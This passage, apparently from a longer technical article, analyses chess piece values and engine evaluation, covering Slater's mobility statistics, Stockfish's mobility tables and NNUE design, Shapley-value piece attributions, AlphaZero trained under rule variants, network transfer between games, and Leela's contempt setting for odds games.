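The predicted value is tanh(0.425) = 0.40. Since a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, this corresponds to an expected score of 70%. With the knight back on the board and everything else unchanged, the total would be 0.875 and the value 0.70, which corresponds to an expected score of 85%.

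Without a product term, the regression subtracts 0.45 inside the tanh for a lost knight whether or not the side to move has an attack. If a lost knight lowers AlphaZero's evaluation less when AlphaZero is attacking, the fit can't detect this and gives one compromise weight. The regression therefore can't test its assumption that each concept's value is independent of context.

### How a program scores mobility

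Stockfish 8's mobility term depends on the number of squares each piece attacks. The code of a later version, in a copy hosted by Hugging Face, shows how such a term works. The program counts the squares a piece attacks within a "mobility area", which leaves out squares guarded by enemy pawns, among others. It then looks up a bonus for that number of squares in a table for each type of piece. Here are some of the entries, in the program's internal units:

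| Piece and squares attacked | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 0 | −62 | −79 |
| Knight, 4 | +3 | +7 |
| Knight, 8 | +37 | +26 |
| Rook, 0 | −60 | −82 |
| Rook, 7 | +30 | +122 |
| Rook, 14 | +67 | +175 |

The first few squares a piece can reach add the most to its mobility score. In the middlegame, a knight gains 65 units as its available squares increase from zero to four, but only 34 from the next four. The rook's mobility score varies by 127 units in the middlegame and 257 in the endgame, when open lines matter more. In contrast, Shannon's formula gave a tenth of a pawn for every legal move, regardless of the piece or the stage of the game.

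### Slater's statistics

Shannon had only guessed how much each legal move was worth. The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater tried to measure it in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), using master games from 1914 to the 1930s. He defined a side's mobility as its number of legal moves. In 78 games that one side had won by move 40, both sides' mobility rose as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The eventual winners had more legal moves on average, and their lead grew as the games went on.

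Slater next looked at games in which material was still level at move 20. He expressed White's lead in mobility as a number *M* between −1 and +1, apparently the difference in legal moves divided by the total. For the result he used White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. The two had a nearly straight-line relationship:

$$f = 0.086 + 1.658\,M$$

With equal mobility, White scored 0.086, because White moves first. If White has 35 legal moves and Black has 28, *M* is 7/63, or 0.11, and *f* is 0.27. Slater found that White also scored 0.27 when a pawn ahead at move 20. Seven extra legal moves were therefore about as good as an extra pawn, not far from Shannon's rough estimate of ten moves.

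Material and mobility still predicted individual games poorly. Slater gave each wrong prediction penalty points, and random guessing scored 89 points per hundred games, as one would expect if mistaking a win for a loss adds two points and mistaking either for a draw adds one. Ranking games by mobility at move 20 lowered the penalty to 63, and adding material lowered it to 55. Part of the remaining error came from the players' later mistakes, which alone accounted for about 40 points per hundred in games annotated by the world champion Alexander Alekhine, so even a perfect judge of the position at move 20 could not have predicted every result.

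In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, Alan Turing accepted Slater's statistics but warned against programming a machine to maximise its mobility. He argued that successful men might send more shirts to the laundry, but sending more shirts would not make a man successful. F. L. Stumpers pointed out that Alekhine had played an opening in which Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility.

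Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage, so it is unlikely to be only a by-product. The timing supports his argument, but a third factor, such as better-placed pawns, could cause both the early mobility and the later advantage. Similarly, the weight that the AlphaZero fit gives mobility doesn't show whether the network rates positions higher because of mobility itself or because of other advantages that usually accompany it.

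### Piece values and squares

Mobility can also explain much of the difference in value between the pieces. A knight can move to two squares from a corner and to eight from the centre, and Betza (1996) calculates in *Footnote* that it averages 5.25 over every square of an empty board. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, gives averages of 8.75 for a bishop, 14 for a rook and 22.75 for a queen, and notes that the method dates to the nineteenth century.

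The order is about right, but the proportions are not. If a knight is worth 3, counting squares makes a bishop worth 5, a rook 8 and a queen 13. The reason is that an empty board exaggerates the reach of pieces that move along lines. *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility*, on the Chess Variant Pages, corrects for this. A rook on a1 always attacks or defends a2, but it reaches a3 only if a2 is empty, and a4 only if a2 and a3 both are. If each square is empty with probability *p*, the expected number of squares in one direction is

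$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots$$

with one term for each square up to the edge of the board. When about 20 pieces remain, *p* is 0.683, which gives the rook an average of 7.88 squares and the bishop 5.81. A queen moves like a rook and a bishop combined, so it has 13.69. Knights jump over other pieces and keep their 5.25.

| Piece | Usual value | Squares, empty board | Value per square | Squares, 20 pieces | Value per square |
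|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 5.25 | 0.57 | 5.25 | 0.57 |
| Bishop | 3 | 8.75 | 0.34 | 5.81 | 0.52 |
| Rook | 5 | 14 | 0.36 | 7.88 | 0.63 |
| Queen | 9 | 22.75 | 0.40 | 13.69 | 0.66 |

With the correction, each square is worth between 0.52 and 0.66 for every piece, compared with 0.34 to 0.57 on the empty board. If a knight is again worth 3, a bishop is worth 3.3, a rook 4.5 and a queen 7.8.

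The choice of 20 pieces makes this agreement less impressive. On a half-full board the method gives a rook only 6.0 squares, which the article considers much too low, and it jokes that 0.683 may be a "Magic Number". Still, the exercise shows why counting material is useful. A rook's current mobility understates its value because exchanges will open lines for it later, and a material count includes that future mobility. Betza's *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 4)* adds that average mobility is a large part of a piece's value but not all of it.

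### Zugzwang

Mobility is not always an advantage in chess. Having another legal move sometimes hurts, because a player may not pass. A player is in zugzwang (German for "compulsion to move") when every legal move makes their position worse.

In one simple position, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, and Black has only a king on c8. If Black is to move, the only legal move is to b7. White's king then goes to d7, and the pawn promotes and wins. If White is to move, the game is a draw. Moving the king to c6 causes stalemate, because Black has no legal move and is not in check, and any other move lets Black capture the pawn. White has several legal moves and Black has only one, but White wins only if Black has to move.

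An extra pawn can hurt its owner for the same reason. Two knights can't force checkmate against a bare king, because the defender can escape by stalemate. If the defender also has a pawn, the pawn may have to move, which removes the stalemate and sometimes lets the knights force checkmate.

Pieces with the same conventional value can also differ in their ability to wait. In the fourth game of his 1971 match against Mark Taimanov, Bobby Fischer made a waiting move with his bishop that left Taimanov to move. A knight can't lose a turn in this way. Taimanov eventually had to give way with his king, and Fischer won.

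The fitted formula can't represent zugzwang, where having the move is a disadvantage, because it adds the same constant *b* and gives mobility the same positive weight in every position. Zugzwang is common in endgames with few pieces but very rare in the middlegame, so it has little effect on weights fitted to a broad sample of positions. AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the point of view of the side to move, so the network itself could learn such exceptions.

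### Overlapping features

An extra piece usually brings extra squares to move to, so material and mobility tend to rise together. The weight a fit gives material therefore depends on whether the fit also includes mobility. Suppose the network's evaluation, before the tanh, is *aM* + *dQ*, where *M* is the lead in material and *Q* the lead in mobility, and suppose *Q* averages *kM*. A least-squares fit on material alone gives material a weight of *a* + *dk*, while a fit on both gives it *a*. With *a* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.5, these weights are 0.4 and 0.3.

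The 0.4 weight on material includes the value of the mobility that usually comes with a material lead, as do the weights in the piece-count fit. The 0.3 weight is the value of extra material when mobility stays the same, as with an extra rook that attacks no useful squares. The six-concept fit also holds king safety, threats and the other terms constant.

When two features are closely related, it is hard to tell from the data how much weight each should get. Slater found a correlation of +0.83 between mobility and control of space, which he measured by the squares in the opponent's half that a player could deny to the opponent. Space may therefore have a low weight in the AlphaZero fit partly because mobility carries much of the same information. Stockfish defines space differently, so Slater's figure is only suggestive. Imbalance overlaps with material because both depend on piece counts,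 but its near-zero weight has independent support, since probes can't recover it from the last block of AlphaZero's network.

### Averages and unfinished exchanges

Standardised weights also depend on the sample. Material is level or nearly level in many positions from human games. If the researchers had sampled more one-sided games, material's standard deviation would have been larger, and its standardised weight would have risen in proportion even though the network was the same.

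The sample also determines how often a material deficit comes with compensation, meaning advantages gained in return for the material. Strong players seldom lose a pawn for nothing, so a player who is a pawn down has often given it up for an attack. These positions make the pawn's fitted weight lower than it would be if pieces were missing without compensation. Pav describes a related problem in fits to game results, where the stronger player is both less likely to fall behind and better at using an advantage. The AlphaZero fit predicts the network's output, so the players' skill doesn't affect it directly, but skill still influences which positions are in the sample.

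An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. An average mobility effect of 0.2 could mean an effect of 0.2 in every position, or an effect of 0.25 in 95% of positions and −0.75 in the remaining 5%, as might happen with zugzwang.

Positions in the middle of an exchange, which Shannon's formula did not cover, cause another error. Pav points out that they make a lead in material look less valuable than it is. AlphaZero's network takes the next capture into account, so it may rate such a position as roughly level.

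Suppose the network rates a lasting three-point lead at 0.42, which corresponds to a weight of 0.15 per point. In one out of ten positions with a three-point lead, however, the opponent is about to win the piece back, and the network rates these at 0. A squared-error fit tends towards the mean rating, 0.38, and gives a weight of about 0.13. An absolute-error fit tends towards the median, 0.42, and recovers the 0.15. This may be why squared error underestimated the piece weights. Using absolute error avoids the underestimate when such positions are a minority, but not when they are common.

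Pav suggests a more direct test: adding a piece to a position or removing one, then comparing the outcomes with and without it. With a value network, this test requires no games, since the network can evaluate both versions of the position.

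## Is a piece worth the same in every position?

A knight is worth three points on average, but its value in a particular position can range from nothing to enough to decide the game. Researchers measure this value by taking pieces off the board and evaluating what is left. Francesco Spinnato did this systematically in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025). One knight accounted for 40 percentage points of its side's winning chances, and another for only 2. Stockfish's neural network still calculates part of its evaluation as a sum over the pieces, but each piece's value in that sum depends on where the kings stand.

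### Removing one piece

A piece's contribution to a position is the evaluation with the piece on the board minus the evaluation without it. Stockfish used to have a command that calculated this for every piece except the kings, using the network without any search, and printed the values on a board. The developers dropped these estimates in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026), a record of changes to the program.

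Removing one piece at a time gives misleading estimates of value when two pieces can do the same job. If White has a king and two rooks against a bare king, White wins easily, but one rook would also be enough. Removing either rook barely changes White's winning chances, so each looks nearly worthless, although together they make up White's whole advantage.

### Averaging over many removals

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this problem. Imagine a board with only the kings, and add the other pieces one by one in every possible order. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in the evaluation when it arrives:

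$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* pieces other than the kings, and *f*(*S*) is the evaluation with only the kings and the pieces in *S* on the board. The fraction is the share of orderings of *N* in which exactly the pieces in *S* come before piece *i*.

Spinnato's simplest example has three such pieces: White's rooks on e3 and e4 and Black's queen on c6. White is to move. Spinnato converted Stockfish's score *s*, in centipawns, to a winning probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.00368*s*</sup>), which ignores draws. There are eight possible boards, and they all appear in this calculation for the rook on e4:

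| Already on the board | White's chance before | After adding the rook | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kings | 50.0% | 98.3% | +48.3 | +4.1 | 1/3 |
| Other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | +1.7 | +1.9 | 1/6 |
| Queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | +26.0 | +3.1 | 1/6 |
| Other rook and queen | 28.3% | 50.0% | +21.7 | +0.9 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the changes in points is +28. The other rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56, so the three cancel out and White's chance stays at 50%. Shapley values always add up to the difference in White's chance between the full position and the board with only the kings, but the values from removing one piece at a time may not. Here those are +21.7, +22.3 and −49.7, which add up to −5.7 instead of 0.

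The same rook on the same square is worth from 2 to 48 percentage points. Part of that range comes from the compression of probabilities near 0 and 100%, but the rook's value in log-odds varies too. The log-odds values are rough, because a rook against a bare king already wins with correct play, and the step from 98.0% to 99.7% mostly reflects how Stockfish scores won endgames. Still, the first rook turns a draw into a win, and a second cannot improve that result.

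### Attributions in particular positions

Spinnato applied the method to positions chosen to illustrate familiar themes. Stockfish 17.1 had five seconds for each real position and a tenth of a second for each altered one, so the results describe the network and search together. These are some of the contributions, in percentage points towards the chances of the piece's own side:

| Position | White's chance | Contributions |
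|---|---|---|
| Open endgame | 81% | White's bishop 36, Black's knight 26 |
| Endgame in which pawns hem in White's bishop | 11% | White's bishop 27, Black's knight 40 |
| Rook endgame with Black's rook shut in | 98% | White's rook 56, Black's rook 32 |
| White's bishop pins Black's queen to its king | 99.9% | White's bishop 41, Black's queen 23, Black's rook 27 |
| White has mate in two | 99.9% | White's pawn 7, White's knight 2 |
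| White's pawn blocks its own rook | 3% | White's rook 30, White's pawn −16 |

Bishops and knights are both conventionally worth 3, but either can be worth more than the other depending on the pawns. The pinned queen contributes less than the rook beside it. In the last position, White's pawn on f4 stands between White's rook and the black king, and without it White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards. The pawn has a negative value for White, which no fixed piece value allows.

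The first three comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because the contributions have to add up to the result, so the winning side's pieces must together outweigh the loser's. White's rook in the third position gets some of its 56 points because White is winning, whatever the reason. This effect can't explain the knight worth 2 points in a winning position or the pawn that hurts its owner. The examples show that a piece's value can vary widely, but a few selected positions can't show how often it does.

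The values also depend on the engine. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. With Stockfish, White's active queen contributed 58 points, almost twice as much as Black's queen in the corner on h8, which contributed 30. White's rook on f6 contributed 41. With Leela, the rook and Black's queen contributed 35 each.

### Attributing the score to concepts

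Earlier, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson had calculated Shapley values for concepts instead of pieces. Their features were the 13 terms of Stockfish's hand-written formula. They used different combinations of terms to predict the evaluations of 100,000 positions, and credited each term with its average contribution to *r*², the share of the variation that the prediction explains. They did this for the hand-written evaluation and for the neural network in Stockfish 14.1:

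| Term | Hand-written formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (marks down leads that are hard to convert) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Sum of all 13 terms | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The first column adds up to 1 because the formula is the sum of its terms. The second adds up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the 13 terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. With either figure, a large part of what the network computes is not a weighted sum of these terms.

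Material makes up 55% of the part of the network's evaluation that the terms explain, almost the same as its 57% share in the formula, although Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material. King safety's share drops much further, from 9% to under 3%, which fits their view that the network judges king safety in its own way. These shares are averages over the whole sample, so a term with a small share could still decide some positions.

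### The two parts of Stockfish's network

Stockfish's network has a separate path for piece values. Each of its basic inputs combines a king's square with the type and square of another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". The 2020 version had 41,024 such inputs from each side's point of view, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Only a few are active at once, one for each piece other than the kings. Each input has a column of learned numbers, and the network adds the columns of the active inputs before passing the sum to its deeper layers. When a piece moves, the program subtracts one column and adds another instead of recomputing the whole sum. A king move changes all the inputs for that king's side, so the program must recompute that side's sum.

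In 2021 the developers sent part of this first sum straight to the output, skipping the deeper layers. The aim, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, was to help the network learn positions with unequal material. Up to a constant factor, the direct part is

$$P = \sum_i w_b(k_{\text{own}}, i) - \sum_i w_b(k_{\text{opp}}, i)$$

where *i* runs over the pieces, each described by its type and square from the point of view of the king in question. The weights *w* depend on that king's square, because the king's square is part of every input. A knight near the enemy king can therefore have a different weight from the same knight when the king is on the other side of the board.

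The subscript *b* is the index of one of eight ranges of piece count, each with its own weights and deeper layers. It equals the number of pieces minus one, divided by four and rounded down, so going from 29 pieces to 28 switches to another set of weights. If the kings stay where they are and the count stays within its range, removing a knight changes *P* by the same amount regardless of the other pieces. Any further dependence on the position has to come from the deeper layers, whose output is *L*.

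In the code from early 2026, Stockfish combines the two almost equally:

$$E = \frac{125\,P + 131\,L}{128}$$

It then reduces *E* by the fraction |*P* − *L*|/18,236, so the score moves towards zero when the two parts differ. Suppose *P* is −300 because a side is behind in material, and *L* is +500 because its pieces are active. Then *E* is about 219, and the correction lowers it by 4%, to about 209. If both parts were about +109, *E* would be almost the same but would not be reduced.

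Next, the program multiplies the score by (77,871 + *m*)/77,871, where *m* is the total material of both sides, with each pawn counting 534. Sixteen pawns alone raise the score by 11%, so the same advantage counts for more when more material is on the board. The program also applies a small adjustment from the search and shrinks the score as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move.

### What the direct sum contributes

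Stockfish's command for inspecting an evaluation labels *P* "Material" and *L* "Positional", but the division is less clean than the labels suggest. Training adjusts both parts to make their combined output accurate. The deeper layers receive information about the same pieces, so *L* can include some of a knight's value. *P* includes the effects of the piece's square, the king's square and the piece count, so it isn't a context-free value of material.

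The direct route doesn't seem essential. The first Stockfish network had none, and it was at least 80 Elo stronger than the hand-written evaluation, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project. AlphaZero's network has none either. These comparisons don't isolate how much strength the direct route adds, but it probably helps by giving the network a first estimate of who is ahead that takes little compute, leaving the deeper layers mainly to correct it.

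In August 2020, Stockfish's developers began using the network only when material was fairly balanced, and the hand-written formula otherwise. This made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo points. When one side is far ahead, a simpler evaluation is often good enough, and the time saved matters more than the lost accuracy.

Later versions of Stockfish used a smaller network for lopsided positions. In the early 2026 code, the program used the small network when a simple count of material showed a difference of more than 962 units. If the small network's score was within 277 units of zero, the program evaluated the position again with the large one. In these positions, a big material lead had not produced a clear advantage, so the other side probably had compensation. Stockfish 19 removed the small network, which improved its play in positions that the small network had handled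 badly.

Stockfish 18 gave its network more information about how pieces relate to one another by adding inputs for pairs in which one piece attacks the other's square. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reports that in one set of test games, this change alone made the program about 14 Elo points stronger than the development version just before it. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The terms in a sum over such pairs would no longer be the values of single pieces.

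### Boards the network never met

Removing a piece can create a position unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's evaluation of that position may be meaningless. For example, removing a pinned piece that belongs to the side to move leaves that side in check. Stockfish's normal evaluation code requires that the side to move is not in check, so the network never evaluates such positions in play, but the old command for estimating piece values passed them to the network anyway.

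Shapley values are more exposed to this problem than single removals. With 14 pieces besides the kings, which Spinnato gives as the practical limit, there are 16,384 possible boards. Comparing the real position with the board missing only the piece in question gets 1/14 of the weight in that piece's value. The rest goes to comparisons between boards that lack other pieces as well, many of which could never arise from the game. When an altered board is illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other side and, if the board is still illegal, records a 50% chance. Both repairs can distort the result, especially in sharp positions, where it matters whose move it is.

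The objection is weaker in endgames. All eight boards in the example with two rooks and a queen are ordinary endgames, and Stockfish correctly rates a lone rook or queen as winning. Letting the engine search also helps, since it can find a checkmate or a capture even if the network misjudges the starting position, but the measurement then no longer isolates the network.

Piece values also vary when they are estimated without removing any pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated them separately for different phases of the game. For both the hand-written formula and the neural network, the other pieces lost value relative to the pawn as the game went on. They suggest that pawns matter more in the endgame, where a one-pawn lead is often decisive.

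## What happens to a piece's value when the rules or the opponent change?

The piece values in the previous sections come from ordinary chess, mostly between players of similar strength, and they change with the rules and the opponent. When DeepMind retrained AlphaZero for a variant in which pawns can also move sideways, a knight was worth about two pawns instead of three. In Antichess, where players try to lose their pieces, most pieces have negative value. Leela Chess Zero can beat good club players after starting without its queen, because they make mistakes that a perfect player would not.

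### Retraining AlphaZero under new rules

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* tried nine changes to the rules of chess. For each one, DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for a million steps, so no network carried over habits from ordinary chess. Each new program then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move. The researchers then predicted the results of these games from piece counts, using the same kind of formula that McGrath and colleagues later fitted to the value head's output. They minimised the squared error and gave the weights in pawns:

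| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
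| Pawns can move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can move two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values changed most in the variants that give pawns more mobility. These values are measured in pawns, so a stronger pawn lowers the value of every other piece. When pawns could move sideways, the knight and bishop lost about 41% of their value, the queen 38% and the rook 47%. A pawn worth about 1.7 times as much would explain most of this, although the rook also lost some value relative to the other pieces.

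The games suggest why pawns gained value. In Torpedo chess, a pawn promoted with a two-square move in 28.7% of games, and Kramnik, a co-author, observed that passed pawns are hard to stop. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is consistent with the fitted values. Removing the pawn's two-square first move changed little, perhaps because each pawn can use it only once.

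The same position can be evaluated differently under different rules. The Chigorin Defence is a slightly doubtful opening for Black in ordinary chess. When pawns could also move sideways, AlphaZero won every game as White from this opening in a small sample at one minute per move, although neither side starts with extra material.

DeepMind cautioned that AlphaZero's games are less varied and usually longer than human games. The fit also includes positions in the middle of an exchange, which can distort piece values considerably.

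### Piece values from human games

Pav measured this distortion on games from Lichess, a free chess server. The study of ordinary chess used about four million games from 2013 and 2014 between experienced players, with at least five minutes each. Pav took one random position from each game and fitted a logistic regression for White's chance of winning, *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_s (s_1 - s_2) + \beta_P\,\Delta P + \beta_N\,\Delta N + \beta_B\,\Delta B + \beta_R\,\Delta R + \beta_Q\,\Delta Q$$

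Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the players' ratings, and Δ*N*, for example, is White's lead in knights. A further term accounts for whose turn it is. Pav included the ratings to keep differences in skill from distorting the piece values. He then converted the coefficients to rating points, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A knight worth 195 points multiplies the odds by about 3, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 75%.

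Ratings are noisy estimates of skill, and the noise weakens the fitted effect of skill. To correct for this, Pav added more noise to the ratings, recorded how the coefficients changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction barely changed the piece values. The knight, for instance, went from 197 points to 195.

Removing positions in mid-capture had a much larger effect:

| Piece | All positions | Next move is not a capture | Neither of the next two moves is a capture |
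|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Knight | 147 | 195 | 199 |
| Bishop | 168 | 214 | 219 |
| Rook | 248 | 311 | 316 |
| Queen | 479 | 650 | 656 |

A queen is worth 8.0 pawns in the first column and 9.6 in the second. Filtering out a second move hardly matters. Pav calls the filter crude because it also removes positions where the side that is ahead is about to win more material.

Piece values also rise during the game. A knight's value increases from 97 rating points between about moves 5 and 10 to 262 between moves 45 and 50, and a pawn's increases from 23 to 92. Pav suggests that an extra piece counts for more when fewer pieces remain. Early material deficits may also come with more compensation, since players often give up a pawn in the opening for faster development.

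### Exploding pieces and losing on purpose

Pav ran the same analysis on variants of chess. In Atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any other pieces except pawns on the neighbouring squares. A player can win by blowing up the enemy king. In Antichess, captures are compulsory, the king is an ordinary piece, and a player wins by having no legal move left, usually after losing every piece. These are the values in rating points, from about 1.5 million positions for Atomic chess and 1.6 million for Antichess:

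| Piece | Ordinary chess | Atomic chess | Antichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 68 | 22 | −49 |
| Knight | 195 | 41 | −38 |
| Bishop | 214 | 55 | −58 |
| Rook | 311 | 106 | −51 |
| Queen | 650 | 222 | −67 |
| King | not applicable | not applicable | +2 |

The Atomic chess values look fairly conventional when measured in pawns: 1.9 for a knight, 2.5 for a bishop, 4.9 for a rook and 10 for a queen. But each piece adds only a fifth to a third as many rating points as in ordinary chess, because one capture can remove several pieces or end the game. A table of values in pawns, like AlphaZero's, would not show this difference.

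In Antichess, a piece's value can change sign during the game. A rook is worth −80 points between moves 5 and 10 but +98 between moves 45 and 50, and a bishop goes from −68 to +21. Early on, an opponent can force a long-range piece into a chain of captures. Late in the game, such a piece may help because it has more moves to choose from, while a player with only pawns has few. Knights have negative value throughout.

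In Antichess, position usually matters more than material. A computer search has proved that White can win by advancing the king's pawn one square on the first move. Advancing the queen's pawn one square instead gives Black an easy win, even though all the pieces are still on the board.

Pav's figures come from games between people, not from a trained network. A value head trained on the results of Antichess games would still have to learn negative values for most pieces, since positive values would make its predictions worse.

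### Reusing a trained network

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested how well networks trained on one game play under different rules. They trained AlphaZero-style networks on many board games, for 20 hours each. They then copied each network to related games, matching inputs with the same meaning, such as the positions of a player's pieces. Each copy played 300 games against a network trained for 20 hours on the new game. The researchers then trained the copy on the new game for another 20 hours and repeated the match.

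Their tests included Hex and Misère Hex, in which connecting the two sides of the board loses the game instead of winning it. These are some of the copied networks' win rates:

| Trained on | Played on | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 7×7 | Hex, 19×19 | 92% | 100% |
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 11×11 | 56% | 73% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3% |
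| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 0% | 22% |

Networks often coped with a different board size, but none won a game when the researchers reversed the winning condition, in either direction. The inputs don't encode which rule applies, so a network trained on Hex gives high values to positions in which it is close to connecting, and its policy head suggests moves that connect. In Misère Hex, both heads therefore favour positions and moves that lead to defeat. Search can reveal near the end of the game that connecting loses, but by then it may be too late to avoid it.

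Retraining often restored the lost performance. However, the 98% result overstates the benefit of earlier Hex training, because the copied network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20. The network from the 19×19 board still won only 3% of its games. Resetting its final layers before retraining didn't help, but the same reset raised the win rate of the Misère network on 19×19 Hex from 22% to 84%. With one training run per combination, the effect of the rules is hard to separate from chance variation in training.

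A less drastic change in the goal can also weaken a network's play. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal connections count. Networks trained on it rarely won at ordinary Hex before retraining, and several still did badly afterward. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value head may be part of the cause, since ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

The most successful transfer between different games was from Minishogi, played on a 5×5 board, to full-size shogi, where the copied network won 97% of its games without retraining. The two games share a goal and most of their pieces. The opponent may also have been weak, because networks complete fewer rounds of training in 20 hours on larger boards.

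A network trained from only one starting position can fail when that position changes. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) describes an AlphaZero program that learned a form of tic-tac-toe with a brick on the board. It won all 100 games against a perfect player with the brick in its usual place, but lost all 100 in a version with a different starting position. A program trained with the brick starting in either of two places won every game in both versions.

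Later evidence comes from a chess network without a value head. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to choose the moves that Stockfish rates best. They tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins Horde by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every pawn.

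The network played legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish or a related program, it came third in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Its Lichess rating was 1550 in ordinary chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. It almost always followed the rules of movement in both variants, but its strategy was much less useful in Horde, where the goal is different.

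In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but the results in its table total 76 for both colours together. Mészáros and colleagues think the network discovered that capturing helps Black. Since the network never trained on Horde, a simpler explanation is that capturing undefended pawns is also good in ordinary chess.

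### Why a lost position can be playable

A player who starts without a queen should lose to a perfect opponent. Against a fallible one, the player's prospects depend on how likely the opponent is to go wrong. If *q*(*a*) is the probability that the opponent plays reply *a*, and *V*(*a*) is the player's expected score after it, the two cases are

$$V_{\text{perfect}} = \min_a V(a), \qquad V_{\text{fallible}} = \sum_a q(a)\,V(a)$$

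In a made-up example, Leela is a queen down and has two options. Exchanging rooks gives it an expected score of 6% whatever the opponent does. Attacking gives it 0% if the opponent finds the only defence and 90% otherwise.

| Move | Opponent always finds the defence | Opponent finds it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rooks | 6% | 6% |
| Attack | 0% | 36% |

The better move depends on the opponent, even when the pieces and rules stay the same. AlphaZero's value head predicts results against AlphaZero itself, so it would rate a position in which it is down a queen as nearly lost. That rating is right for games against itself but too pessimistic for a game against an amateur.

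### Contempt

Leela's first method for giving odds was a setting called contempt. It corrects the value head's output for an assumed difference in rating, without retraining the network. The program converts the value head's probabilities of winning, *w*, and losing, *l*, to an average advantage μ and a spread *s*, using the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>):

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu - 1}{s}\right), \qquad l = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-\mu - 1}{s}\right)$$

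It then raises μ by *ks*², where *k* grows with the contempt setting, and converts the result back to probabilities. (A further adjustment can change *s* to reflect the players' strength.) Because the increase depends on *s*, sharp positions, where draws are unlikely, gain more than quiet ones. Here is an example with *k* = 0.5:

| Position | Win / draw / loss before | Expected score before | Win / draw / loss after | Expected score after |
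|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 / 60 / 35 | 35% | 7 / 65 / 29 | 39% |
| Sharp | 25 / 20 / 55 | 35% | 50 / 21 / 29 | 61% |

The program rates the two positions equally without contempt, but with contempt it gives a much higher rating to the sharp one, where a weaker player has more chances to go wrong.

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, reports the program's first three months of games started without a knight. With a contempt setting of 450, it played at an estimated international rating of 2630, which is grandmaster strength, in games of at least five minutes per side. In one-minute games against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560, it won 178, drew 2 and lost none.

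The developers explain the difference by noting that extra thinking time helps the player with more material avoid mistakes, and so helps that player much more than it helps Leela. How much a missing knight hurts Leela therefore depends on the clock as well as on the opponent.

### Networks that learn to play without pieces

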